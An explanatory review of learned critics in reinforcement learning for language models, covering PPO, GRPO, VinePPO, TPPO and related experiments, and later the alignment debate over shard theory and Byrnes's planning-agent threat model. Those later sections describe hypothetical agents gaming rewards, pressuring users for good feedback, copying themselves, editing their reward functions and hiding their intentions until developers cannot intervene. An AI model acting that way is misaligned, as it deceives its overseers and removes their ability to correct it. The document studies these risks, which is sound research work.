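| Without equal token weights | 53 |
| Without imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| Without several answers per prompt | 55 |
| Plain PPO | 5 |

Without value pretraining, the model collapsed in the same way as under plain PPO, despite the other six changes. The losses from removing each change separately add up to 123 points, more than twice the 55 points that separate plain PPO from VAPO. The effects therefore overlap, and the 49-point loss without pretraining is not pretraining's share of the improvement. Yue and colleagues repeated the full version three times and got peak scores of 60 to 61 each time, but they give only one score for each version with a change removed.

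### How strong the case against the critic is

The best evidence that the critic's initialisation caused the damage is that the policy keeps its long answers after value pretraining, which changes the critic's starting point but not the policy, checker or reward. Yuan and colleagues also measured the advantages before and after pretraining, which connects the critic's predictions to the change in length. The evidence is stronger than in CoinRun, where the actor and critic relied on different features but nobody swapped the critic.

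PPO's clipping rule can also make training collapse. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a small model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve at least sometimes. With ordinary PPO, the model's reward collapsed even at λ = 1, where critic errors cancel from the average update. Limiting the absolute change in a token's probability, instead of the relative change, made training stable.

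When Qi and colleagues then lowered λ to 0.99, training became unstable again. The critic was predicting values outside the possible range of rewards, and restricting its output to that range restored stability. Training the critic on final scores instead of bootstrapped targets helped further, which supports decoupled GAE more clearly than Yuan and colleagues' own table does. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from warming up the critic on this small dataset, so pretraining may not matter in every setup. Clipping alone probably does not explain the collapse that Yuan and colleagues observed, because VC-PPO recovered with the ordinary clipping rule.

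In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue that PPO's loss can itself change answer length. They calculate that, for λ below 1, the loss averaged over an answer's tokens favors short answers when the reward is positive and long ones when it is negative. When they trained a model on four problems it consistently failed, with a constant reward of −0.5, its answers grew longer as the loss fell.

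If most of the model's early answers in Yuan and colleagues' experiment were wrong, this account predicts that answers would get longer, but they got shorter. However, the calculation assumes that the reward minus the critic's last prediction has the same sign as the reward. This is false if the critic predicts −2 just before a wrong answer with a reward of −1, because the difference is +1. The same formula then favors short answers, again because of the critic's error. The value of the loss is also an imperfect guide here, because the gradient determines which tokens become more likely.

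A more direct test would keep the critic copied from the reward model and set the actor's λ to 1. If the critic's later predictions caused the collapse, answers should stay long, although the updates would be noisier. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Yue and colleagues report this test.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used plain PPO with λ = 1 and no critic pretraining, and answer length and scores rose. Its 32-billion-parameter model reached 48.1 on AIME 2024. With λ = 0.95, reward rose slowly and answer length became unstable. Yuan and colleagues had found 0.95 better than 1 for the actor, but only after pretraining the critic, so a lower λ may help only once the critic is reasonably accurate. The critic in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* started from the base language model with a random output layer, so the result doesn't establish whether λ = 1 would have protected the policy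 from a critic copied from a reward model.

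## How accurate critics are when checked, and training without them

Yuan and colleagues fixed their language model by retraining its badly initialised critic, but a critic that starts well can also be inaccurate. Researchers who compared ordinary PPO critics' estimates with true values found large errors, even in critics that seemed accurate by the usual measures. Many developers of language models have stopped using critics, although several groups tried to bring them back in 2026.

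### Critics for simulated robots

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) examined the critics of PPO and its forerunner TRPO on simulated robots. They used λ = 0.95, so each critic served as a baseline and also supplied predictions in place of later rewards. Each critic was trained to match its own earlier prediction plus the estimated advantage.

The critics fitted these targets well, even on steps held out of training, but their predictions on the held-out steps were about 50% away from the true values. On the training steps, the predictions were close to both the targets and the true values, which suggests that the critics had partly memorized each batch. The comparison with true values seems to use observed returns, and a single return depends partly on chance, so some of the 50% may be noise rather than critic error.

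To see how much the critic reduced noise, Ilyas and colleagues estimated the policy gradient several times from fresh data, without changing the policy, and measured how well the estimates agreed. They got much better agreement using a value function fitted to 5 million steps than using the critic. The critic gave better agreement than no baseline, but only slightly at about 2,000 steps per update, the usual amount. With so little data, the estimates resembled the true gradient only weakly, and some were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with it.

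Agents trained without a baseline nevertheless earned little more than a tenth of the reward. That is a surprisingly large effect for such a small reduction in noise, but these agents may have lacked more than the baseline. In the noise measurements, "no baseline" meant replacing the advantage with the full return, which also removes bootstrapping. If the training runs did the same, the difference in reward shows the combined value of using the critic as a baseline and for bootstrapping.

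### Testing a critic on unfinished answers

True values are easier to measure for language models than for robots or games, where most simulators only let a program restart from the beginning. A language model's state is just text, so researchers can give the model an unfinished answer, have it write many continuations and calculate the fraction that end correctly. That fraction is a Monte Carlo estimate of the unfinished answer's value.

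The test needs many continuations. If the true value is 0.5, an estimate from 256 continuations has a standard error of about 0.03, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.044. Changes in value smaller than that can't be distinguished from noise.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) tested the critic of a 7-billion-parameter model that was learning to solve competition mathematics problems. They had chosen λ = 1 after searching for the best PPO settings, so the critic served only as a baseline. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the step with the highest Monte Carlo value, estimated from 256 continuations per state. For most of training, the critic did hardly better than guessing, which would succeed about 20% of the time.

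Yet the same group's critics had passed a standard check, explained variance, which measures how much of the variation in returns a critic accounts for. They scored between 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect. A critic can score well on this measure by recognizing which problems are easy, but that doesn't help it choose among five steps in the same solution.

Choosing the best step can be difficult even for a good critic, because most steps barely change the chance of success. But Kazemnejad and colleagues identified the best step with high accuracy using only nine continuations per state, so the critic had real differences to find. The critic's errors also grew toward the end of a solution, and the researchers suspect it had memorized typical openings and could not generalize to the more varied text that followed.

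VinePPO has no critic and estimates the value at each reasoning step from nine continuations. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. This is the one-step TD error with Monte Carlo values in place of a critic's predictions, so it has no bias. Each update took up to five times as long as PPO's on a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as long on a 7-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best score in about a third of the time on the smaller model and two-thirds on the larger.

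This result doesn't show how much PPO's poor baseline hurt its performance, because VinePPO also replaces the single final score with an average. Suppose the chance of success is 50% both before and after a step. Even with a perfect baseline, PPO's signal at λ = 1 would have a variance of 0.25, because the final answer is still either right or wrong. VinePPO's signal would be less noisy, with a variance of about 0.056.

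The solutions in these experiments had at most 1,024 tokens. Sampling continuations from every step takes a lot of compute when answers are much longer, which is one reason to want an accurate critic.

### Predictions that stay flat

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that a PPO critic could tell promising answers from poor ones but missed changes in value within an answer. They call this *value flattening*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and estimated the true value at 19 points in each of 64 answers, using 128 to 256 continuations per point. The true value often changed sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's prediction hardly moved or moved the other way.

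They saw the same pattern in FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. As they enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate.

Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training target. They set γ and λ to 1, so every token in an answer has the same target, the final score R. If v_t is the prediction at token t and v̄ is the average prediction over all T tokens, the critic's loss on that answer is

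(1/T) Σ_t (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ_t (v_t − v̄)²

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the answer. It is zero only if the critic predicts the same value throughout, so the loss penalizes predictions that change.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *TPPO* that, even with this penalty, the average loss over all possible answers is lowest when every prediction equals the true value, so the best predictions aren't necessarily flat. For example, suppose that halfway through its answer a model chooses between a method that always works and one that never does, picking each half the time. The true value is 0.5 before the choice, and 1 or 0 afterward, depending on the method chosen.

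| Critic | Error of the average prediction, squared | Variance penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 0.5 throughout | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Predicts the true values | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

Even with the penalty, the accurate critic has half the loss. But it must first learn which method works, and until then, changing its prediction only increases the loss. The penalty therefore matters most when the critic has little data.

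The other cause Li and colleagues propose is repetition. Neighboring states in an answer differ by one token, and the researchers found that these states produce very similar updates to the critic. Training on every token adds up thousands of these updates, which can make the critic's predictions for different parts of the answer more alike.

The proposed remedy, SP³O, trains the critic at only three points in each answer: 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. Answers of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth point at 95%. The critic still makes a prediction for every token, and the rule for updating the policy stays the same. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests. GRPO is a method that doesn't use a critic.

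| Model | PPO | GRPO | PPO with the critic trained at a few points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.60 | 39.26 | 45.57 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.50 | 47.91 | 50.51 |

The improvement over PPO was 8 points on the smaller model but only 2 on the larger. It also depended on which positions in the answer were used. On the smaller model, three random positions gave a score of 36.59, below ordinary PPO, while positions at 20%, 50% and 80% gave 44.65. Both choices limit the variance penalty to three predictions, so a weaker penalty can't explain the improvement by itself. Spacing and coverage of the whole answer seem to matter more. When Li and colleagues left out the position at 95%, the score fell to 44.10 and the rate of repetitive output rose from 1% to 18%.

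The new critic tracked changes in true value within an answer more closely than the ordinary critic. Its error was 36%, 11% and 21% lower at the 30%, 60% and 90% points of the answer. It was trained at those same points, so the figures are weaker evidence of its accuracy elsewhere. The researchers also checked a few sample answers at more points, and its predictions were again closer to the true values.

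### The direction of value changes

Wang and colleagues tested only whether a critic's prediction moves in the right direction. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with PPO. At five checkpoints, they had the model answer 64 problems eight times each and estimated the true value at nine points in every answer. Testing both PPO and their own method this way took about 5.9 million continuations.

The standard critic got the direction of change right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, compared with 50% for a coin flip. When the model wrongly claimed in one answer that an equation had only one solution, its chance of success fell by 99 percentage points, but the critic's prediction rose by almost 4.

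Their method, tracking-value PPO (TPPO), builds the critic's prediction from changes. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the value is the probability of success. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of each new token a:

log-odds of V(s′) − log-odds of V(s) = log [P(a | s, success) / P(a | s, failure)]

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). If the chance of success is 50% and the next token is four times as common in answers that succeed as in answers that fail, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1 and the chance of success becomes 80%. The TPPO critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum from log-odds to a probability. It trains on the same final scores as an ordinary critic, but with a cross-entropy loss, which suits probabilities.

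TPPO raised the average mathematics score from 34.6 to 41.6 on the 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5 to 45.9 on the 8-billion-parameter model. The critic itself improved much less. When Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of critic for the same fixed policy with the same loss, the standard critic predicted the direction of changes in value correctly 50.70% of the time and TPPO's critic 52.71%, with slightly overlapping 95% confidence intervals. Noise in the Monte Carlo values explains only part of this low accuracy, because the figures rose only to 51.14% and 53.94% when counting only changes larger than their standard error.

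The gap was wider when the critics trained alongside their policies, between 3.9 and 6.8 points at the last four checkpoints. Wang and colleagues also compared the sign of each advantage with the sign calculated from Monte Carlo values. From the second checkpoint on, the signs matched 15 to 20 points more often for TPPO than for PPO.

This second measure is probably a weak test of the critics. At λ = 1 the advantage is the final score minus the prediction, so its sign depends only on whether the answer was correct, for any prediction between 0 and 1. The Monte Carlo advantage has the same sign unless all the continuations end the same way as the original answer, in which case it is zero and counts as a disagreement. The measure therefore mostly reflects how often the outcome was still uncertain.

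We can check this against the number of neighboring points with different Monte Carlo values, which also depends on how often the outcome was uncertain.

| Policy updates | TPPO's lead in sign agreement, points | TPPO's lead in share of neighboring points with different values, points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 15.3 | 13.8 |
| 300 | 16.6 | 14.8 |
| 400 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| 500 | 19.4 | 18.9 |

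The two columns are nearly the same, even though the right-hand one doesn't involve the critics' predictions. TPPO's policy seems to have written answers whose outcomes stayed uncertain for longer. The best direct evidence that TPPO's critic is more accurate is therefore the comparison under a fixed policy, where it did better by two or three points.

### Why a better baseline can help

In all three language-model tests, λ was 1, so the PPO critics were baselines. A baseline's errors provably cancel out of the average policy update, yet Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both got better policies by changing only the critic.

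Li and colleagues explain in an appendix that the critic's errors cancel over all the tokens the policy might choose in a state, but that a real batch rarely contains more than one choice from the same state. If the critic's error in state s is ε(s), the batch's update contains an extra term, −ε(s) ∇ log π(a|s), for the chosen token a. This term averages to zero over many batches but not within one.

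In the example with two methods, suppose the model chose the method that never works, so its final score is 0. The table shows the signal for each part of the answer.

| Critic | Tokens up to and including the choice | Tokens after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts 0.5 throughout | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Predicts the true values | −0.5 | 0 |

Nothing the model writes after the choice can change the result. If a thousand tokens follow, the flat critic still makes all of them less likely, while the accurate critic leaves their probabilities unchanged. A language model almost never returns to exactly the same unfinished answer, so in practice training has to rely on updates from different answers canceling out.

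Even with the accurate critic, sound reasoning before the wrong choice gets the same −0.5 as the choice itself at λ = 1, and only comparison with other answers separates them. A better baseline reduces noise after the outcome is settled, which is a smaller benefit than identifying the wrong step.

Li and colleagues divide the error in a batch's gradient into two parts. One comes from the critic's average error on each answer, and the other from the critic's failure to track changes within the answer. Each part is at most the corresponding critic error times the typical size of the policy's log-probability gradients. Su and colleagues found on a small task that baseline errors can also affect PPO's clipping.

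This explanation fits Ilyas and colleagues' finding that a typical gradient estimate is mostly noise, since even a modest reduction in noise might then matter. But that finding does not test the explanation directly. Researchers could do so by repeating the comparisons with much larger batches. If better critics help by reducing noise, their advantage should shrink as the batches grow.

### Replacing the critic with a group average

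In GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Every token in answer i gets the same advantage:

Â_i = (R_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +2.65, while if four are correct, each gets +1. A correct answer therefore counts for more on a harder problem. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

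The reinforcement signal in GRPO contains only rewards, as in REINFORCE, so no learned value prediction can mislead the policy. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that the signal is still biased, because each answer's reward is part of its own baseline. Subtracting this baseline does little harm, because it shrinks every update by the same proportion. With eight answers, the result is exactly seven-eighths of the difference from the average of the other seven. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it changes how much each problem counts. RLOO, a related method, removes the bias by comparing each answer with the average of the others and not dividing.

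Developers had practical reasons to train without critics. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say in *Bringing Value Models Back* that an accurate critic for a large language model is difficult and expensive to train, while simpler methods without one perform competitively. In Kazemnejad and colleagues' setup, the critic for a 7-billion-parameter model and the critic's optimizer needed 112 gigabytes of memory, which doubled the total memory required. The critic also had to process and learn from every answer.

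Dropping the critic sacrificed little accuracy because ordinary critics weren't adding much. GRPO uses the group average, which estimates the value at the start of an answer, as a flat baseline for every token in that answer. A PPO critic with value flattening provides only a slightly better baseline, so the two methods' scores are close. In Li and colleagues' experiments, GRPO scored higher than PPO on the smaller model and lower on the larger one. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GRPO scored about a point higher on both.

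GRPO needs several answers to every prompt, and when the first half of a failed answer is sound, it can't give that half more credit than the second. Both problems get worse as tasks get longer.

### New critics in 2026

The learned critics in the work of Li and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues are part of a wider effort to make critics worth the resources they take. In their main experiments, both groups used the critic only as a baseline. Wang and colleagues also tried λ = 0.95 and a version with λ = 0 that treats a stretch of text as one action. In those runs, the critic's later predictions also entered the policy update, and TPPO still scored higher than PPO.

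Shan and colleagues blame the usual design, in which a critic reads the unfinished answer and immediately outputs a number. They trained such critics on a fixed policy, at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with ten runs per size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied widely between runs at every size.

Their explanation comes from complexity theory. A transformer that answers in one pass can do only a limited amount of sequential computation, however wide it is. Researchers have constructed tasks whose value functions probably need more. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. The theory concerns constructed tasks, so it doesn't prove that judging an unfinished mathematics answer is too hard for one pass. The comparison of critic sizes is more relevant evidence.

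Shan and colleagues therefore built a *generative critic*, a language model that reasons in words about the unfinished answer before scoring it from 0 to 10. Dividing the score by 10 gives the predicted chance of success. The prompt also includes the size and recent success rate of the model being judged, because a stronger model is more likely to complete the same unfinished answer correctly.

The critic was trained first to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5 and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 − (R − v)², where v is its prediction and R the final score. The second stage mattered most, reducing the critic's mean squared error from 0.137 to 0.051. GPT-5 itself had an error of 0.129 when given the same prompt. A capable model can judge whether reasoning is sound and still predict poorly how often a particular weaker model would finish it correctly.

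Shan and colleagues also tested whether the critics could find the best of several possible next passages.

| Number of candidates | Guessing | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Their ordinary critic did better than Kazemnejad and colleagues' near-chance result would suggest. One possible reason is that it was trained on a fixed policy, while the critics in the VinePPO comparison were trained as the policy changed.

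The generative critic improved the policy only slightly. After training, the average score on six mathematics tests was 51.90 with the generative critic, 50.39 with a pretrained ordinary critic and 50.22 with GRPO. Each round of training required about 2.1 times the resources of standard PPO. Shan and colleagues set λ to 1 and describe the critic's estimates as a baseline, so the improvement again comes from reducing noise in the updates, not from removing a bias in their average.

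A *privileged critic* gets information that the actor doesn't have. In mathematics training, for example, the critic could be given the correct answer, which would help it detect errors in the model's reasoning. For video games, Liu and colleagues gave the critic an input identifying the level the agent was playing. Shan and colleagues' critic is privileged in a minor way, since it gets the policy's success rate and the policy doesn't.

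With λ = 1, a privileged critic serves only as a baseline, and the proof covers it as long as its extra information doesn't depend on the action chosen. The correct answer to a problem meets this condition because it is fixed before the model starts writing, but the final score of the model's own answer does not. At lower λ, the critic also supplies predictions in place of later rewards, so its errors can bias the policy.

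Best Practice Critic Optimization, Qi and colleagues' method, can give the critic a larger role by setting the actor's λ to 0.99 instead of 1, so that the critic's predictions at later steps enter the policy update. The critic itself trains on final scores, so these predictions don't enter its own targets.

Critics are most attractive for long agent tasks, such as writing and testing a program over many turns. GRPO gets its baseline by averaging over several runs of each task, which is slow when each run is long. A critic can supply a baseline for a single run. When Wang and colleagues sampled one answer per prompt, TPPO scored 44.9 on the 8-billion-parameter model, close to its 45.9 with eight answers. Li and colleagues list other critic-based methods from 2026, including one for training agents asynchronously and one for agents that compress their context as they work.

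Wang and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter model on multi-turn scientific coding problems, with responses of up to 20,000 tokens. PPO lowered the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 61.9 to 57.6, while TPPO raised it to 73.1. The critic again served only as a baseline. In tasks with hundreds of decisions, a single final score is a very noisy signal for each decision, so developers have a reason to lower λ and rely on the critic's later predictions, despite the risk of bias.

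## The argument that an agent's values come from its critic

Reward trains the critic, and the critic's predictions reinforce the actor. According to the argument, the actor therefore comes to pursue whatever the critic learned to predict, even if the designer intended something else.

Reward trains the critic, but how much the critic reinforces the actor depends on the algorithm. In DDPG, the actor's whole training signal comes through the critic, while in PPO at λ = 1 the critic's errors cancel out of the average update. The conclusion about what the actor pursues is even less certain, because the critic's signal can strengthen an action without making the actor rely on the same feature as the critic. In CoinRun, for example, the critic predicted reward from the end wall, but the actor ran through it.

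### Shard theory

Much of the debate about where an agent's values come from draws on shard theory, an account of how reinforcement produces values in people and perhaps in AI. In the online essay series *Shard Theory*, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) treat a value as an influence on decisions that is active only in some situations, and they call this influence a shard. In one essay, *The shard theory of human values*, Pope and Turner use the example of a child who drinks juice. The resulting reward strengthens whatever computations led to the juice, and over time these form a juice shard. When the shard is active, it favors plans that the child expects to lead to juice.

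Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents trained this way will mostly not pursue reward itself. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing trash, cans and arm movements when the button is pressed, so the update strengthens those computations. The robot might later learn that the button changes its network, but its training has not reinforced plans to press it.

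Training favors agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it favors pursuing reward no more strongly than pursuing anything else that goes along with it. If the robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also favors reaching red objects. He allows that agents may develop weaker, secondary values about reward. If an agent already makes decisions by thinking about reward, training could also reinforce that habit.

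The essay does not mention a learned critic. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits its argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent learns a policy without planning in a model of its environment. He names PPO, which usually has a critic, and REINFORCE, which has none, so his argument can't depend on a critic. The juice example doesn't need one either, since the reinforcement could come from reward or from a critic's prediction.

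Turner's reasoning counts against part of the argument about critics. If reward doesn't become an agent's goal just by reinforcing its actions, a critic's prediction doesn't either. The critic affects which actions become more likely, and so which habits the actor forms. But the actor doesn't necessarily learn to seek states where the critic's prediction is high, and the actor in CoinRun didn't.

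### Training a policy and choosing between plans

Shard theory gives a critic's predictions a more direct role if the agent uses them to make decisions. Most of the critics discussed so far trained a policy that could then run without them. An agent can also keep using its critic after training to choose between plans as it acts.

Suppose the delivery robot simulates going through each door and picks the one whose hallway has the higher predicted value. The critic correctly predicts 0.8 for the left hallway but predicts 0.9 for the right, where the true value is 0.4. If the critic served only as a baseline, this error would cancel on average, but a robot that plans with the critic goes right on its first trip, before any update. Training the critic on full returns might make the error less likely, but once the error exists, the robot chooses the wrong door whatever the setting of λ.

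The critic's predictions then influence decisions directly, so they count as values in Pope and Turner's sense. The argument no longer depends on an actor having learned anything from the critic.

A program can use a critic in both ways. In the comments on Turner's later post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), a reader pointed out that tree search, which compares sequences of future moves, maximizes reward directly. Programs like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, use learned estimates to guide such a search, then train the estimates on its results. Turner agreed with several of the reader's points. His argument about model-free policies therefore doesn't establish what a planning agent would pursue.

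### Byrnes's model of a planning agent

*My AGI Threat Model* (Byrnes, 2021) describes a possible design for a planning agent with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning abilities as broad as a person's. The agent has three parts that learn. A world-model predicts what will happen, a planner proposes what to do, and a value function (the critic) determines how desirable the predicted result is. Programmers write a fourth part, which calculates the reward. Byrnes thinks this design is likely because it extends programs such as MuZero, which plans with a learned model of a game, and because he believes the human brain works in much the same way.

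The value function takes its input from concepts in the world-model, so it can assign a value to an idea such as "differentiate both sides of the equation". Suppose it assigns a high value to inventing a better microscope, and the planner works out that this requires a smaller laser. The value function then needs to assign a high value to inventing that laser. Byrnes therefore assumes that the world-model, the value function and the planner all keep learning after the agent goes into use.

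He splits the problem of giving such an agent the right goals into two parts. *Outer alignment* means that the programmed reward matches what the designers want. *Inner alignment* means that the value function matches the sum of the rewards that will follow. The agent's goals depend on its value function when it plans, so either a misspecified reward (an outer failure) or a critic error (an inner failure) can give it the wrong goal.

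The comparison with the sum of rewards answers an early objection to the post. Byrnes had originally compared the value function with the reward function itself and said they must differ because they take different inputs. A commenter replied that the two are supposed to differ. If an agent gets a reward for being high up, the top of a slide gives a high reward but has a low value, because the agent will soon be at the bottom. The right test is whether the value function correctly predicts future rewards. Byrnes agreed and said he would change the post.

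The difference in inputs still matters under this test. An agent can assign a value to an idea that no reward has ever followed, such as an operation to change its own reward system. The value function has no direct evidence about such an idea, so its prediction depends on how it generalizes from other experience. The same commenter suggested that accuracy on average is not enough for a value function to count as aligned, and that its predictions must almost never be catastrophically wrong. This standard is sensible for planning, since a single badly overrated plan can determine what the agent does.

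### Why the value function might not match the reward

Byrnes allows that a value function may sometimes converge to the sum of rewards, especially if the reward is simple. He doesn't expect this to happen reliably, for five overlapping reasons.

- **Ambiguous rewards.** Many value functions fit the same history of rewards but make different predictions in new situations. CoinRun's critic fitted its training rewards whether it relied on the coin or the wall.
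- **Mistaken causes.** The learning algorithm has to work out what caused an unexpected reward, and it can get this wrong. Byrnes gives the example of the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she was in love, but was coming down with the flu.
- **Conflicting values.** A person may value both candy and health. At a moment when she isn't hungry, she can throw out all her candy and make it harder to buy more. In the same way, one of an agent's values could permanently shut out others that the reward was supposed to keep in balance.
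- **Changes in the world-model.** An agent that values doing what its programmer wants may at first model the programmer as having one consistent set of wishes. Once it learns that people's wishes conflict, it is no longer clear what its goal refers to.
- **Control over its own training.** An agent that understands how it learns can protect its current values by controlling which rewards it receives. People do something like this when they leave their phones across the room to avoid checking Facebook.

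Some of these are not always critic errors. For example, Byrnes says a penalty can be ambiguous between punishing lying and punishing getting caught lying. If the program can penalize only the lies that people detect, a critic that predicts a penalty only for getting caught is correct. The designers' mistake is then in the reward, and making the critic more accurate would not help.

Conflicting values and changes in the world-model are hard to test for in advance. Byrnes imagines an AGI that works helpfully for seven years and then changes its view of the world after reading a philosophy book. The agent's control over its own training is a more serious problem for correcting a critic, because the agent's current errors could lead it to avoid the experiences that would fix them. Byrnes doesn't estimate how likely each problem is, so the list shows how alignment could fail but doesn't establish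 that it usually would.

Some researchers doubt that solving inner and outer alignment separately is the best approach. Byrnes himself isn't sure the division is useful, and he finds it more promising to address both at once, for example by examining the agent's concepts directly. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) summarizes an essay in which Turner criticizes the common plan of writing down what we want very accurately, training an AI on it, and getting the AI to care only about that objective. Turner argues that every step contains either a serious, unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. If he is right, an agent could have good values even if its critic didn't match the programmed reward.

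### The critique of "The Era of Experience"

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, applies his argument to a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver proved the result behind DDPG's actor update, and Sutton helped create the 1983 pole balancer. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, using rewards based on measurements such as profits, exam results or heart rate. A neural network would choose and combine the measurements to suit each user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's feedback would adjust this network over time.

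Most of Byrnes's objections concern the reward. An agent could raise a user's step count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, or improve a student's Spanish results by bribing the examiner. If users' feedback becomes part of the reward, the agent could pressure them into giving good feedback. Byrnes also argues that letting the system choose among many combinations of measurements doesn't help if every combination rewards some dangerous behavior. None of these failures involves an error by the critic. The tracker would record more steps on the paint shaker, and an accurate critic would predict that.

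His objection about the critic concerns plans the agent has not tried. A planning agent receives the reward for a plan only after carrying it out, so it has to rely on its critic to judge the plan beforehand. Temporal-difference training makes the critic approximate the programmed reward in familiar situations, but people want these agents to come up with unfamiliar plans. After an ordinary failure, the reward corrects the critic for next time. If the plan was to copy the agent to another computer or edit its reward function, the correction may come too late.

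Byrnes's clearest example of such a mismatch is that many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. He says that their reward function would give the drug a high reward, but their value function assigns it a low value, and the value function determines what they do. Some people who are already addicted go further and take a medicine that changes how the drug affects them.

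The example shows that a learned value can override an immediate reward, but it doesn't necessarily show that the critic is wrong. Addiction might lead to illness and lost relationships, so avoiding the drug could bring more total reward over a lifetime. A value function that rejected the drug would then be correct. To show an error, we would need to know that taking the drug would have led to more total reward.

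Silver and Sutton could also reply that developers already find and fix such problems. When an agent does something unwanted, developers turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes agrees that this works now and expects it to keep working for a while. He thinks it will fail once an agent can plan well enough to anticipate the developers' intervention, since the agent might then hide its intentions until they can no longer stop it.

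Byrnes goes further and says we can be "all-but-certain" that such an agent would only pretend to be kind, unless someone invents new techniques. His case relies mainly on the reward. He thinks people's innate reward systems make kindness and following social norms feel good in themselves, and that nothing in Silver and Sutton's proposal does the same for an agent. Critic errors alone would not justify this confidence, because an unpredictable critic might overrate a harmless plan as easily as a harmful one. He does not extend the conclusion to the language models of early 2025, because he believes they got most of their behavior from imitating human text.

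### What further learning can correct

Byrnes assumes that the critic keeps learning, and corrective feedback removes some of its errors. In the example with two doors, suppose each trip to the right hallway moves the critic's prediction for that hallway a tenth of the way toward the return. After three trips, the prediction has fallen on average from 0.9 to about 0.76. That is below the 0.8 the critic predicts for the left hallway, so the robot will usually have changed doors by then.

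If the planner always chooses the option with the higher prediction, the critic may never correct its prediction for an undervalued option. If the critic had put the left hallway at 0, the robot would keep going right and never discover the mistake, because the prediction for the right hallway would stay above 0. If a wrong choice destroyed the robot, it would have no further trips to learn from. Developers may also freeze the critic before they release the agent, so later experience can't correct it.

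Even when learning works perfectly, it moves the critic toward the programmed reward. Suppose the designers want the robot to recharge its battery, but their program gives a reward of 1 for touching any dock. There are two docks, and the nearer one has no power. At first, the critic predicts 0.5 for the near dock and 0.9 for the far one, so the robot goes to the far dock and recharges. After a few trips to the near dock, the critic learns that touching it also gives a reward of 1. Its prediction for the far dock stays at 0.9, which is correct because the reward there is discounted for the longer trip. The robot now goes to the near dock and doesn't recharge.

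Here the critic's original error hid the designers' mistake, and correcting the critic made the robot less useful. Byrnes thinks it is possible but unlikely that errors in the reward and the critic would cancel out in general, and he finds no reason to expect this from Silver and Sutton's proposal. Even when the errors cancel, as with the two docks, further learning can undo the effect.

### Agents that seek high evaluations

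A planning agent can also make critic errors matter more by searching for them. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, another essay in the series by Pope and colleagues, Turner objects to designs in which an actor looks for plans that an evaluator will rate highly. An adversarial input is one that makes a learned system give a badly wrong output. If the actor's goal is a high rating, a plan that fools the evaluator is as good as one that does what the designer wanted. The evaluator must therefore be right about every plan the actor might find.

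An actor that searches more plans is more likely to choose one that its critic has overrated. Suppose the critic wrongly rates one plan in a thousand above every correctly rated plan. An actor that considers ten random plans has about a 1% chance of finding an overrated one. With a thousand plans the chance is 63%, and with five thousand it is over 99%. At that point the critic's errors almost always decide what the agent does, even though the critic is as accurate as before.

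Turner's alternative is an agent whose values guide its search instead of serving as a score to maximize. Someone who wants candy thinks about where to get some. She might mistake something else for candy, but she doesn't look for things she would mistake for it. Similarly, most people who want a million dollars don't try to trick themselves into believing they have it. Turner therefore thinks imperfect values need not be dangerous in the way an imperfect evaluator is.

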